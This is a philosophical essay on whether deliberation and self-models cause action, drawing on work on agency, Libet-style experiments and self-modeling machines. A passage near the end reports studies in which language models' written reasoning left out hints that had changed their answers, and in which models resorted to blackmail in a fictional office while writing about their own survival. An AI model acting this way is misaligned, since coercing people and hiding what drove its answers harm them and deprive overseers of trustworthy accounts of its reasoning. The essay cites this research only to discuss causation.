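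Ismael's argument rebuts the idea that the past forces the robot down a corridor, but it is still true that, given the past and the laws, only one setting of the decision will ever occur. She accepts that her account may not provide what the philosopher Galen Strawson calls "ultimate, buck-stopping responsibility", and thinks that people should revise their idea of freedom accordingly. Her argument is about earlier causes, so it doesn't settle whether the decision itself causes anything or only the circuits that carry it do.

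### Is the freedom only in the description?

Ismael values the cut for the information it adds. The physicist Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, focuses on what the cut leaves out, and holds that to treat something as an agent is to ignore some of the physical links that lead to its behaviour. A gas heats up when something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives a mass of air down a mountainside. The person and the wind both count as agents for someone who is studying the gas and ignores what made them push. A meteorite is likewise an agent for someone studying the surface of the Moon.

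Rovelli recognises that people usually mean more than this. We could reconstruct the internal workings of a computer that controls a door, but those of a man deciding whether to open it are too complex, and Rovelli calls him an "independent agent". Suppose such an agent can take any of N courses of action. If we describe the world only by its large-scale features, the N possible histories are the same before the choice and differ after it. This is compatible with determinism because each large-scale history corresponds to a great many exact microscopic histories, and small differences that the large-scale description omits determine which of the N histories the world follows.

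He also argues that choosing requires an increase in entropy, the physical measure of disorder, because picking one of N options produces log<sub>2</sub> N bits of information. In his model, a warm body occasionally touches one of N cooler bodies and passes some heat to it. Before the contact, all the cooler bodies have the same energy, and afterwards one of them has more, so a single past leads to N possible futures. This may help explain why choices affect the future and not the past. But this is a very limited account of choosing, because the warm body doesn't represent or compare options.

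The corridor robot doesn't fit Rovelli's account of independent agents. Its program is simple enough to reconstruct, and the sensor reading and the map determine its route without any hidden microscopic differences. Yet forcing a different decision still changes its route. If freedom depended on other people's ignorance, a better brain scanner would make a man less free without changing anything about him. Rovelli is right that we ignore the arrows leading into a variable whenever we intervene on it, but a decision's effects depend on the arrows leading out of it, which remain however much we learn about its causes.

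Whoever draws the model chooses where to cut it, but the resulting powers aren't only products of that choice, because it doesn't determine what happens after the cut. No description will get the robot down corridor A in 3 minutes. The harder problem is that there may be very strange ways to divide the world into parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagined two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a group of people. The other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, and so reaches different conclusions about what each part can do and what caused what. The first Martian can reply that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads will stop interacting with each other but will go on interacting with their bodies.

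McCarthy and Hayes supported this with a counting argument. Of all the automata with a given number of states, very few can be divided into two parts that exchange only a few different signals. An automaton that can be divided this way is very unlikely to have a second such division that isn't just the first with the states renamed. They concluded that the ordinary division of the world into people and things is almost certainly objective, and that the same is true of claims about what people can do.

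They only sketched the count, and the real world is not an automaton drawn at random. The argument also gives no reason to prefer people to the cells that compose them or the companies that employ them. It does show that some boundaries are better than others. Where the corridor robot's decision reaches its motors, a single letter crosses the boundary. Far more information would cross a boundary that enclosed half the processor and a piece of the wall.

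### A test that separates planners from tables

McCarthy and Hayes's cut leaves out the rule that produces the decision. To distinguish the deliberating robot from the one with the table, we have to ask how that rule would change if the world were different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not have been larger if the pipe had been wider.

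Their main tool is the mechanism variable. An ordinary variable in a causal model records what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse turns. A mechanism variable records the rule by which an ordinary variable depends on its causes, such as the mouse's policy for turning. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

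(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose somebody now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and the mouse switches to choosing left. The ordinary arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position and from there to the cheese. Between the mechanisms there is an arrow in the opposite direction, from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's policy. The mouse's policy depends on what its choices lead to.

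The test looks for arrows of this kind:

1. Hold all the variables fixed except two, change one of these and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, mechanism variables included.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, take the ordinary variable whose mechanism is at the start of the arrow and remove all its effects. See whether the response survives. The mouse still responds to the placing of the cheese, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to the ice.
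3. Take the ordinary variable whose mechanism is at the end of the arrow, remove its effects too, and see whether the response disappears. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, it would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a goal and the one at its end a decision. Group connected goals and decisions together as one agent.

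The mouse's decision is therefore its choice of direction, and its goal is the cheese. Its position is only a means to that goal. Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents always choose optimally. Another is that no two agents share a goal. When a human and a robot assistant have the same goal, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent.

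For the corridor robots, lengthening corridor B was an experiment of this kind. Once the deliberating robot had the new map, its policy changed from "A if clear, B if blocked" to "always A", so there is an arrow from the mechanism for the arrival time to the mechanism for the decision. Nothing in the model comes after the arrival time, so the arrow passes the check in step 2. For step 3, suppose that a porter will carry the robot down A whatever it decides, and that its map includes this fact. The two predicted times are then always equal, and the program chooses B in a tie, so the length of corridor B no longer affects the robot's policy. The arrow passes this step too, so the robot is an agent whose goal is to arrive early.

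The robot with the table kept its policy, so it isn't an agent. But the table together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have written "blocked: A" if corridor B had taken 15 minutes at the time. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat. If its heater began to cool the room, the thermostat on the wall would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. Likewise, a program that learns by trial and error adapts during training and usually stops adapting once its makers freeze it. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

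A weak point of the test is its requirement that the system be able to find out about the change. The technician alters the deliberating robot's memory when she loads a map, just as she would alter the other robot's by loading a new table. We want to say that she informs the first robot but reprograms the second, because a map describes corridors and a table specifies actions. The experimenter has to recognise that difference before the test begins.

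An agent can also pass the test without deliberating. A robot that timed its trips and gradually came to favour the faster corridor would pass without ever representing a trip it hadn't made. The test detects policies that depend on the consequences of actions, and deliberation, habit and training all produce such policies.

### Does the answer depend on where we draw the boundary?

If the table is an agent with its designers and not without them, one may suspect that agency depends on the observer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the model includes. They describe a designer whose blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer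 becomes the decision, and if she leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. The same dependence appears in a common type of learning program made up of an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which predicts how well they will turn out. A detailed model of this program contains two agents, and a coarser model contains one.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, turn this into a general thesis. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition requires a prior choice:

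- **Boundary:** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action:** Whether an action starts in the system depends on the choice of causal variables, as in *Discovering Agents*.
- **Goal:** We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting it at 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill.
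- **Adaptation:** A fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

The corridor robot with the table illustrates the last of these, because it turns into B when A is blocked but never changes its table. Abel and colleagues call the set of choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame. They argue for this philosophically but don't yet have a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a good frame.

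They also call the choices arbitrary, which is more than their argument shows. Speed is relative to a frame too, but people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. "The table is not an agent" and "the table with its designers is an agent" are both true because they are about different systems. There can also be good reasons to prefer one boundary to another. Someone who wants to know what the robot will do tonight, after the builders and designers have finished their work, should leave the designers out.

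The thesis is strongest against the idea that there is a single correct list of the world's agents. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that deliberation affects action, because forcing the robot's decision changes its route whether or not anyone has drawn a boundary that makes it an agent. Whether describing the robot as an agent adds any causal power is a separate question.

### Does causation come from deliberation?

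Some philosophers reverse the order of explanation and use decisions to explain causation. Like Ismael, they are struck that causes don't appear in the basic equations of physics. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, defends their comparison of causation with colour. On a familiar theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. The agency theory ties causation to human beings as agents, much as this theory ties colour to them as observers.

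One difficulty is that earthquakes have causes, although nobody can move continental plates. Menzies and Price replied that seismologists can produce the effect in simulations that resemble the real plates in the essential respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these respects must be causal, since a small model can easily leave out processes that matter at full scale. Free action also fails to separate causes from mere signs. If an experimenter looks up the air pressure and freely sets a barometer's needle to match it, the needle will still correlate with the weather without affecting it.

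Modern definitions of an intervention deal with the barometer by requiring the right kind of causal history instead of a free act. This makes the account circular, because it also defines causes in terms of interventions. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, think that a circular definition may still be correct, but that it leaves unexplained how anyone first acquires causal knowledge. They argue that we can build the interventionist notion of a cause from a more primitive one based on agency.

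The agency theory faces its own charge of circularity, because "bringing about" is already a causal notion. Menzies and Price answered that people learn this notion from examples, as they learn "red" from samples, because everyone has experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Price now prefers a different answer. He concedes that constructing causation out of agency would be circular, but he aims instead to explain how creatures like us came to think and talk in terms of causes. His explanation can describe their behaviour in causal language, provided that they didn't need such language themselves to start thinking and talking this way.

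One could also escape the circle by treating the ability to act as basic and defining even physical laws in terms of it. "If the match is struck, it will light" would then be a claim that an agent able to strike the match could refute. Price thinks making agency a basic ingredient of the world would be as bad as the circle. It would not help with the corridor robot, because the robot's program explains its ability to choose.

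Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, doubts that experience solves the problem, since the experience of acting may already involve causal concepts. She therefore describes deliberation entirely in terms of belief. While someone deliberates, her beliefs must leave open what she will decide, but they must imply that she will do whatever she decides. On this account, A causes B if deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence for B. For example, Tamsin's taking her umbrella causes her to stay dry because her deciding to take it for that purpose is good evidence that she will.

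Fernandes uses this to explain why causes come before their effects. People deliberate before they decide, and she argues that this undermines any evidence the decision would otherwise give about the past. They deliberate first because they have memories and other records of the past but none of the future. Critics may suspect that the notion of evidence already relies on causation, since we often explain why one thing is evidence for another by citing causes. She replies that we understand what it is to have good grounds for a belief without first understanding causes, and that some theories of objective chance yield evidential relations without mentioning causes.

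Her account gives the right results for the corridor robot. If an engineer sets the robot's decision to B in order to send it down B, the engineer's choice is good evidence that the robot will go there, but setting the lamp to B for the same purpose is no evidence. However, someone who believes that the circuits alone cause the robot's movement could accept both results and say that the evidence in the first case comes from the charges the engineer had to move.

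## Do self-models and deliberation drive action, or only report on it?

An action that seems to result from a decision may instead be caused by the circuits that carry the decision, or by a separate process in the same machine. A fourth corridor robot could run the same simulations as the deliberating one, compare 5 minutes with 8 and display "A, because it is quicker" on its back, while its wheels follow the old two-entry table. If an engineer forced its decision to B, the display would change but the route would not. This robot has a self-model and goes through every stage of deliberation, but these produce only a commentary. Some philosophers and psychologists think people work in roughly the same way.

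### Termites and ships

Daniel Dennett is the best-known philosopher to have suggested that self-models only report on action. As Ismael (2006) reads him in *Saving the Baby*, the brain is a collection of subsystems that each do their own work, and the "I" who narrates a person's life is a useful fiction. On this view, the narrative no more produces behaviour than an engine's smoke powers the engine. Dennett compares the mind to a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds and sends out raiding parties although no termite has a plan.

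Such a colony is self-organising, meaning that its order arises without central coordination, from parts that respond to their own surroundings. *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (Ismael, 2010) gives the example of slime mould. When food runs short, the separate cells release a chemical called cAMP. Any cell exposed to it releases more, and every cell moves towards the highest concentration, so they gather in one place and grow into a stalk with a cap. Each cell only responds in a fixed way to the chemical around it, even though it looks as if something had summoned them all.

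Ismael contrasts this with what she calls a self-governing system, such as a ship that steers by a map. She counts the crew, the instruments and the computers as parts of the ship. The crew take readings, which fix the ship's position on the map. A computer compares that position with the destination, works out alternative routes and issues a command, which the crew carry out by setting the rudder and sails. The ship's movement changes the next readings, and the cycle repeats. No member of the crew needs to know where the ship is. The information comes together only on the map, which the computer uses to calculate its commands.

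She uses the ship to compare three designs for a mind. In a self-organising mind, the senses feed directly into separate motor systems. In a navigating mind, information from the senses goes onto a central map, passes through a cycle of deliberation and then governs the body. The design she attributes to Dennett has the same map and deliberation, but they produce only talk, while other subsystems control the body. The robot with the display has this design. Ismael objects that a map and a narrative take a lot of resources, and such things rarely evolve unless they bring a benefit. This objection is not decisive, because a narrative could bring other benefits, such as helping people explain themselves to each other.

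### What a self-model is supposed to add

Ismael has a better argument, which is about what navigating systems can do. She describes a system's behaviour at any moment by a response function, which assigns a response to each stimulus. The robot with the table has a fixed function. A robot that timed its own trips could alter its function, but only after many trips, whereas the deliberating robot altered its function as soon as it had the new map. We could write the difference like this:

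- Robot with the table: response = f(stimulus)
- Deliberating robot: response = g(stimulus, own position, map, goal)

When the position, the map or the goal changes, the second robot immediately responds differently to the same stimulus.

Slow learning can keep up with features of the world that change slowly, but a moving animal's location changes too fast. Ismael therefore concludes that an animal needs an explicit representation of its location to adapt its responses to it. Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT built robots out of independent reflexes. They were extremely fast, but she argues that nobody could program them to carry out long and complex plans without adding a self-model of this kind. A central model also gives outsiders a single place to intervene. Nobody can give an order to an ant colony, but a legislature can get Walmart to take bullets off its shelves by ordering head office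 to do it.

Internal variables are not enough to make a system self-governing. A ticket machine's response to a coin depends on how many coins it already holds, but it has no map of anything. Ismael requires changes in how a system responds to follow changes in its circumstances. She also suggests that a self-governing system's behaviour can be more complex than the stimuli it receives, whereas an ant's winding path gets all its complexity from the ground. But she admits that there is no neutral way to measure the complexity of a stimulus, so comparing the two cannot serve as a test. As with McCarthy's criterion for choosing, one has to examine the system's internal workings.

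Ismael compares the self-model's role to that of a chief executive in a bureaucracy that mostly runs itself. The heart and the immune system, for example, work without it. In *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) describes this executive process as weighing competing drives and appetites against each other and against larger aims, then reaching an all-things-considered judgement about what is best for the whole system. The judgement belongs to the whole person, much as a verdict belongs to the jury rather than to any one juror. Ismael adds that a habit, unlike digestion, counts as something a person does because the person can bring it under the control of deliberation. This connection is looser than causation, since a habit can be open to deliberation even when the person does not deliberate.

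Ismael's book *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016) develops the picture by comparing a person to a corporation with an executive committee. Hoefer (2016), in a review of the book, finds it unclear what conscious experience contributes. A corporation is not conscious, although its directors are, and if their consciousness were part of the explanation, the comparison would put little people back inside the brain. Deng and Landsman, in *Does physics make us free?*, object that Ismael assumes the comparison without arguing for it, and that her book contains no cognitive neuroscience. They also ask who constructs the point of view out of which, on her account, a self emerges. The ship example partly answers that question, because the crew can keep the map up to date without any of them understanding the whole. The complaint about neuroscience is harder to answer, because the example shows only that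 a self-model could govern behaviour, and we would need evidence about brains to show that ours do.

Hoefer's other objection concerns Ismael's view that the laws of nature do not force anyone's actions. In the book she supports this view by treating the laws of the universe as a whole as patterns in everything that happens, including those actions. Hoefer replies that the threat of determinism arises from laws about small systems, such as Newton's, together with the assumption that the description leaves nothing out. Human actions do not help make that assumption true. He would prefer to say that if Mary had chosen differently, some microscopic details of the past would have been different. This is a serious difficulty for Ismael's defence of freedom, but it does not affect her contrast between ships and termites, which is between two kinds of organisation.

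### Which part of the person acts?

Even if a person's deliberation governs her body, one may wonder what is left for her to do if her beliefs and desires cause the movement. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent, and David Velleman gave it an influential form in 1992. Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, describes the two kinds of case Velleman relied on. In one, an addict who wants heroin goes to his dealer, believing that the dealer has some, yet he may be a helpless bystander to his own craving. In the other, a man offends a friend because of a desire he is not aware of. In both cases a desire and a belief cause the behaviour, as the standard theory of action requires, but the person does not seem to participate fully in it.

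Harry Frankfurt proposed that a person must identify with the desire that moves her, that is, want it to move her. Gary Watson replied that she might not identify with that second desire either. Velleman therefore looked for a motive that nobody can step back from, because it drives people to step back from their other motives. He chose the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Anyone who asks whether she has good reason to keep this desire is already acting on it, and if she suppressed it, she could no longer act as an agent. Velleman concluded that this desire plays the role of the agent.

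Speaks thinks that Velleman conflates two desires. One is the desire to act for some reason or other, which a person plausibly cannot lose, but which does not help her choose between rival motives. The other is the desire to act for the best reasons, which would help her choose, but which she can lose and still act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele objects more simply that agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. Mele thinks the addict does take part in his own actions, though in a defective way, so Velleman has at most found a "shrinking agent". Michael Bratman looks instead to a person's long-standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons, since these help to unify her life over time. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the search for the agent among the workings of her mind and holds that we should look for her in the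 world she inhabits.

Nobody expects any one component of the corridor robot to be the robot. When the result of its simulation steers the wheels, the robot has chosen. The robot with the display is in something like the addict's position, because the table moves it whatever the result of its comparison. On this view, the addict differs in which of his internal processes control his movements, and experiments could in principle identify them. This will not satisfy some philosophers, who think that the agent herself causes her actions and that no event inside her does. But a person exists before, during and after her action, so it is hard to see how she alone could explain why it happened when it did.

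### Is thinking something we do?

People also seem to direct their own thinking, for example when they do mental arithmetic or force themselves to concentrate. In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger distinguishes these mental actions from mental behaviour, such as mind wandering. The main difference is that a person can stop a mental action. He calls this ability "veto control" and thinks that people lack it while their minds wander, and so control their thoughts for only about a third of their conscious lives.

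In Metzinger's explanation, a brain network produces a constant stream of stray thoughts, any of which the person could go on to think about deliberately. Now and then, frontal regions of the brain select one and briefly bring it under deliberate control. Metzinger proposes that the brain then forms an "epistemic agent model", a conscious model of itself as something that knows things and can act to find out more.

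Metzinger leaves open whether this model has any causal role. It might be an idle by-product, or it might be the component that makes control of thinking possible. A third possibility is that most mental actions begin without the model and produce it at the end. It would then represent control that the brain had already achieved, and perhaps make a veto possible. Metzinger says that the available data do not decide between these options, but he suggests an experiment. If researchers could block a person's access to the model, and her mind then began to wander, that would be evidence that the model helps keep her thinking focused.

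According to the good regulator theorem, a famous result from cybernetics (the study of control systems), every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) revisit the theorem in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* to ask how learning machines might use a compressed representation of their world. Metzinger warns against reading too much into the theorem. It requires the regulator's states to correspond systematically to the states of what it regulates, but it does not require a separate model that the regulator consults. The robot with the table was a good regulator until the builders arrived, although it never deliberated. It got itself to the room as quickly as possible, and the table's two entries corresponded to the two states of corridor A.

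Metzinger also explains how a self-model can be useful but misleading. People are unaware of the events that lead to a shift of attention, so the shift seems to come from nowhere, and the brain represents it as something the self started. That representation would be false about where the shift came from, but it could still help the brain control what happens next.

### The case for a narrator

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that conscious intentions precede actions without causing them. On his theory, unconscious processes produce both the intention and the action. People infer that the intention caused the action when it comes just before the action and matches it, and when no other cause is apparent.

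Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) tested part of this in *Apparent Mental Causation*. A participant and the experimenters' accomplice together moved a pointer over a screen full of small pictures, stopping every half minute or so. The participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the accomplice secretly forced the pointer to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the participant heard its name before or after the stop. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they heard the word one or five seconds before it than if they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after.

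The experiment shows that people can take credit for a movement that somebody else made. It changed what people thought had caused the stop, but it did not test whether changing an intention changes the movement, so it does not show that intentions do nothing when people move by themselves. Critics of Wegner's theory made a similar point, that the feeling of agency may sometimes be wrong even if intentions usually cause the actions they are about. Later work suggests that the feeling does not come from inference alone. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it predicts the resulting movement, and a match between this prediction and sensory feedback seems to contribute to the feeling of having acted.

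In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many studies in which participants explained their behaviour by reasons that could not have been the real ones. They argued that people interpret their own behaviour instead of observing its causes directly, and an interpretation can be correct. Nisbett and Wilson rejected the conclusion that reasons do not cause actions, although psychologists often cite their review as evidence for it.

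### Libet's clock

A 1983 experiment by Benjamin Libet and his colleagues seemed to show that people become aware of deciding to move only after their brains have begun preparing the movement. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) describes the method. Participants watched a dot travel round a clock face, moved whenever they wanted, and then reported where the dot had been when they decided to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements. It began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while participants dated their urge to about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded from this 350-millisecond gap that the brain starts such movements unconsciously.

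Even if he was right, deliberation could still cause action. The corridor robot compares its options without, as far as anyone knows, being conscious of anything. If a person's brain weighed her options before she became aware of the result, the weighing could still determine what she did. Libet's finding casts doubt on the causal role of conscious intention, but on that of deliberation only to the extent that deliberation has to be conscious.

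Libet's participants also had nothing to deliberate about, because they had already agreed to move and no moment was better than any other. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 review, emphasizes this and argues that the conscious intention to move was in place before the readiness potential began, and that only awareness of the exact timing came late. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) lists four features that help make an action voluntary: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. The movements in his task were highly spontaneous but had little to do with reasons.

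Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012) questioned whether the readiness potential reflects a decision at all. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, they proposed that activity x in the brain drifts up and down, and that a movement begins when x happens to cross a threshold. In each short interval Δt,

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

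Here I is a weak, constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and kx is a leak that grows as x grows. The push and the leak balance at x = I/k, a little below the threshold. The remaining term is noise, where ξ is a new random number at each step and c sets the size of the noise. So the instruction brings the brain close to moving, and chance determines when it moves.

The model explains why researchers see a smooth build-up. They line up many recordings by the moment of movement, when x crossed the threshold, and average backwards. This selects stretches in which x was rising, so the average climbs even if nothing in the brain made a decision when the climb began. Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by interrupting participants with clicks at random times and asking them to press a button as soon as they heard one. The model predicts the fastest responses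 when x is already high, and the recordings before the fastest responses did drift in the direction of a readiness potential.

Newer work also distinguishes the readiness potential from an unconscious decision. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) describes the potential as a product of averaging, since about two thirds of single trials show a negative shift and about a third show a positive one. According to *Probing for intentions* (2025), the early part of the potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. Researchers still dispute what it does reflect. If Schurger's model is correct, Libet did not find a decision that came before awareness. But the model also leaves out deliberation, because it describes how people move when they have no reason to prefer one moment to another.

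### Choices that matter

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Uri Maoz and his colleagues (2019) compared deliberate and arbitrary choices. Participants saw pairs of charities and pressed a key to choose one from each pair. In the deliberate condition, the chosen charity could receive $1,000. In the arbitrary condition, both charities would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but was absent before deliberate ones.

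Conclusions from Libet's task therefore may not apply to choices that people make for reasons. But the donation experiment found only that one signal was missing, which does not show that conscious deliberation caused the donations. Unconscious processes that don't show up in that signal could also have caused those choices.

To show that deliberation affects behaviour, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether behaviour changes. *Neurocognitive free will* (Hills, 2019) reviews experiments that do this. When people try to produce random sequences of numbers, they become more predictable if they are under time pressure or must also keep track of a changing list of letters, which competes for their attention. Effortful control evidently influences what they do, but it is harder to say which part of it matters, since the extra task also takes up memory. Producing random numbers is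 also very different from weighing consequences.

Other experimenters ask some participants, but not others, to decide in advance when and where they will do something, such as exercise or go for a medical check. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found that planning improved people's success by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as a medium to large effect. This is much better evidence that decisions affect action than Libet's clock can provide, because it compares people who made a decision with similar people who did not. It still doesn't show whether the improvement was caused by the awareness of planning or by the brain processes that came with it.

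### Machines with removable self-models

Engineers can interfere far more precisely with machines. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that started without a model of its own shape. The robot made a movement, recorded its sensor readings and generated several models of its body that could explain them. It then chose a movement for which the models predicted different results, so the result would rule some out. After several rounds, it used the best model to work out a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

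Here the self-model fits Ismael's navigating design, since the robot tries out gaits in the model and then walks using the one that worked best. Later machines have needed less help. *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson, 2025) describes robots that learn a model of their own body from ordinary video of themselves moving, and use it to plan movements and recover from damage. But a model of one's body is very different from the running autobiography that Dennett called a fiction.

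Andrew Wilterson and Michael Graziano (2021) came closer to a model of the mind in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*. Their network had to catch a moving object that it could see clearly only within a movable "spotlight" of attention. In one condition, it received a simple representation of where the spotlight was, which they called an attention schema. With the schema, the network learned the task. When they switched the schema off after training, its performance dropped sharply. A network that lacked the schema from the start learned poorly, although its other inputs contained enough information in principle.

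The drop in performance when the schema was disabled after training proves little by itself, because disabling almost any input that a trained network relies on will damage its performance. The poor learning without the schema suggests that a model of attention is useful for controlling attention. But the researchers had built the schema in, so the result doesn't show whether a system would develop one unaided. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention* (2024), Lotta Piefke and her colleagues gave a similar network spare capacity that it could use in any way. The harder it was for the network to determine where its attention was, the more of this capacity it used to track its attention.

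A self-model can also affect a system that never uses it. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Vickram Premakumar and his colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify images or text and, as an extra task, to predict their own internal states. The networks became simpler by two measures, probably because a simpler network is easier to predict, and the effect grew as the researchers gave the extra task more weight. After training, the predictions don't affect the network's other outputs, just as the words on the fourth robot's back don't affect what it does. But learning to make them changed how the network classifies. Disconnecting the self-model after training would not reveal this influence, because it occurred while the network was learning.

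### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each piece of their output depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer, whereas the robot's display cannot affect its route. Paul Bogdan and his colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Thought Anchors*. They had a model rewrite one sentence of its reasoning, let it continue to an answer many times, and compared these answers with those that followed the original sentence. A few sentences had a large effect, typically ones that set out a plan or backtracked on an earlier step.

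This shows that the text influences the answer, but the text could do that without being the deliberation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and his colleagues added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, so the written reasoning often left out something that affected the answer. It can also include reasons that make little difference. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Uzay Macar and his colleagues studied models that resorted to blackmail in a fictional office and wrote about their own survival while doing so. Replacing the sentences about survival had little effect on whether the models chose blackmail. The researchers also found that a deleted step often reappears later in the reasoning, so a step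 may have mattered even if the answer stays the same after it is deleted. The case for counting written steps as part of the deliberation is strongest when the model cannot reach its answer without them, just as someone doing long division may need the figures she has already written down.

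## Does the physical cause leave the decision nothing to do?

Anyone who changes a decision to see what follows also changes the physical state that underlies it. An engineer forces the corridor robot's decision to B by altering charges in its memory, and researchers who rewrite a sentence of a language model's reasoning alter what the hardware computes next. The behaviour changes in both cases, but a sceptic can attribute this entirely to the physical changes. Jaegwon Kim developed this suspicion into an argument against the cause claim, the claim that the decision, and not only the circuitry, is properly called the cause.

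### Kim's argument

Suppose corridor A is clear and the robot has decided on A. Applied to the robot, the argument goes like this:

1. Distinctness: the decision is not the same thing as the pattern of charge that carries it.
2. Physical closure: the turning of the wheels has a cause, so it has a sufficient physical cause, which at that moment is the pattern of charge together with the rest of the machinery.
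3. Exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, unless the event is overdetermined.
4. No overdetermination: the turning of the wheels is not overdetermined.

It follows that the decision does not cause the wheels to turn. The words "at the same time" allow for chains of causes, so light reaching the sensor a moment earlier can also be a cause. An event is overdetermined when each of two independent causes is enough to produce it, as when two assassins hit the same victim at the same instant. The decision and the charges are not independent, because the charges cannot be as they are without the decision. If they were independent, every action would involve a coincidence like that of the assassins.

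The evidence for closure comes partly from the history of physics, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Descartes believed that the total quantity of motion in the world stays constant, but that a mind could still change a moving body's direction without changing its speed. Leibniz showed that the conserved quantity includes direction, which ruled this out. Helmholtz later added the conservation of energy. Neuroscientists have since traced many kinds of behaviour to processes in the brain without finding anything that required another cause.

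Interactionist dualists, who think that a nonphysical mind acts on the body, reject closure. Epiphenomenalists accept the conclusion and hold that brain activity causes decisions, which themselves cause nothing physical. The philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished having a reason from acting for it. A student may want both to impress his teacher and to know the answer, yet ask his question only because he wants to know. Epiphenomenalists have trouble explaining what makes this true if neither desire causes him to ask.

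Kim himself gave up distinctness for many mental states. If the decision is the pattern of charge, there is only one cause, so nothing competes with it. This view is attractive for a single robot, but an older robot that runs the same program on relays also decides on A without any such pattern of charge, so deciding on A cannot in general be the same thing as having that pattern. A defender can reply that each particular decision is identical to some particular physical event. The question then is whether the event had its effect because it was a decision for A or because it was that exact pattern, and the same argument applies to these two features.

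Nonreductive physicalists, who hold that mental states depend on physical ones without being identical to them, usually reject exclusion. In *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, List and Stoljar offer them a reply based on two senses of "distinct". Being red and being coloured are distinct in the weak sense that they are two properties, even though nothing can be red without being coloured. Two properties are distinct in the strong sense only if each can occur without the other. The exclusion principle is most plausible for properties that are distinct in the strong sense. The decision and its exact pattern of charge are distinct only in the weak sense, because the pattern cannot occur without the decision.

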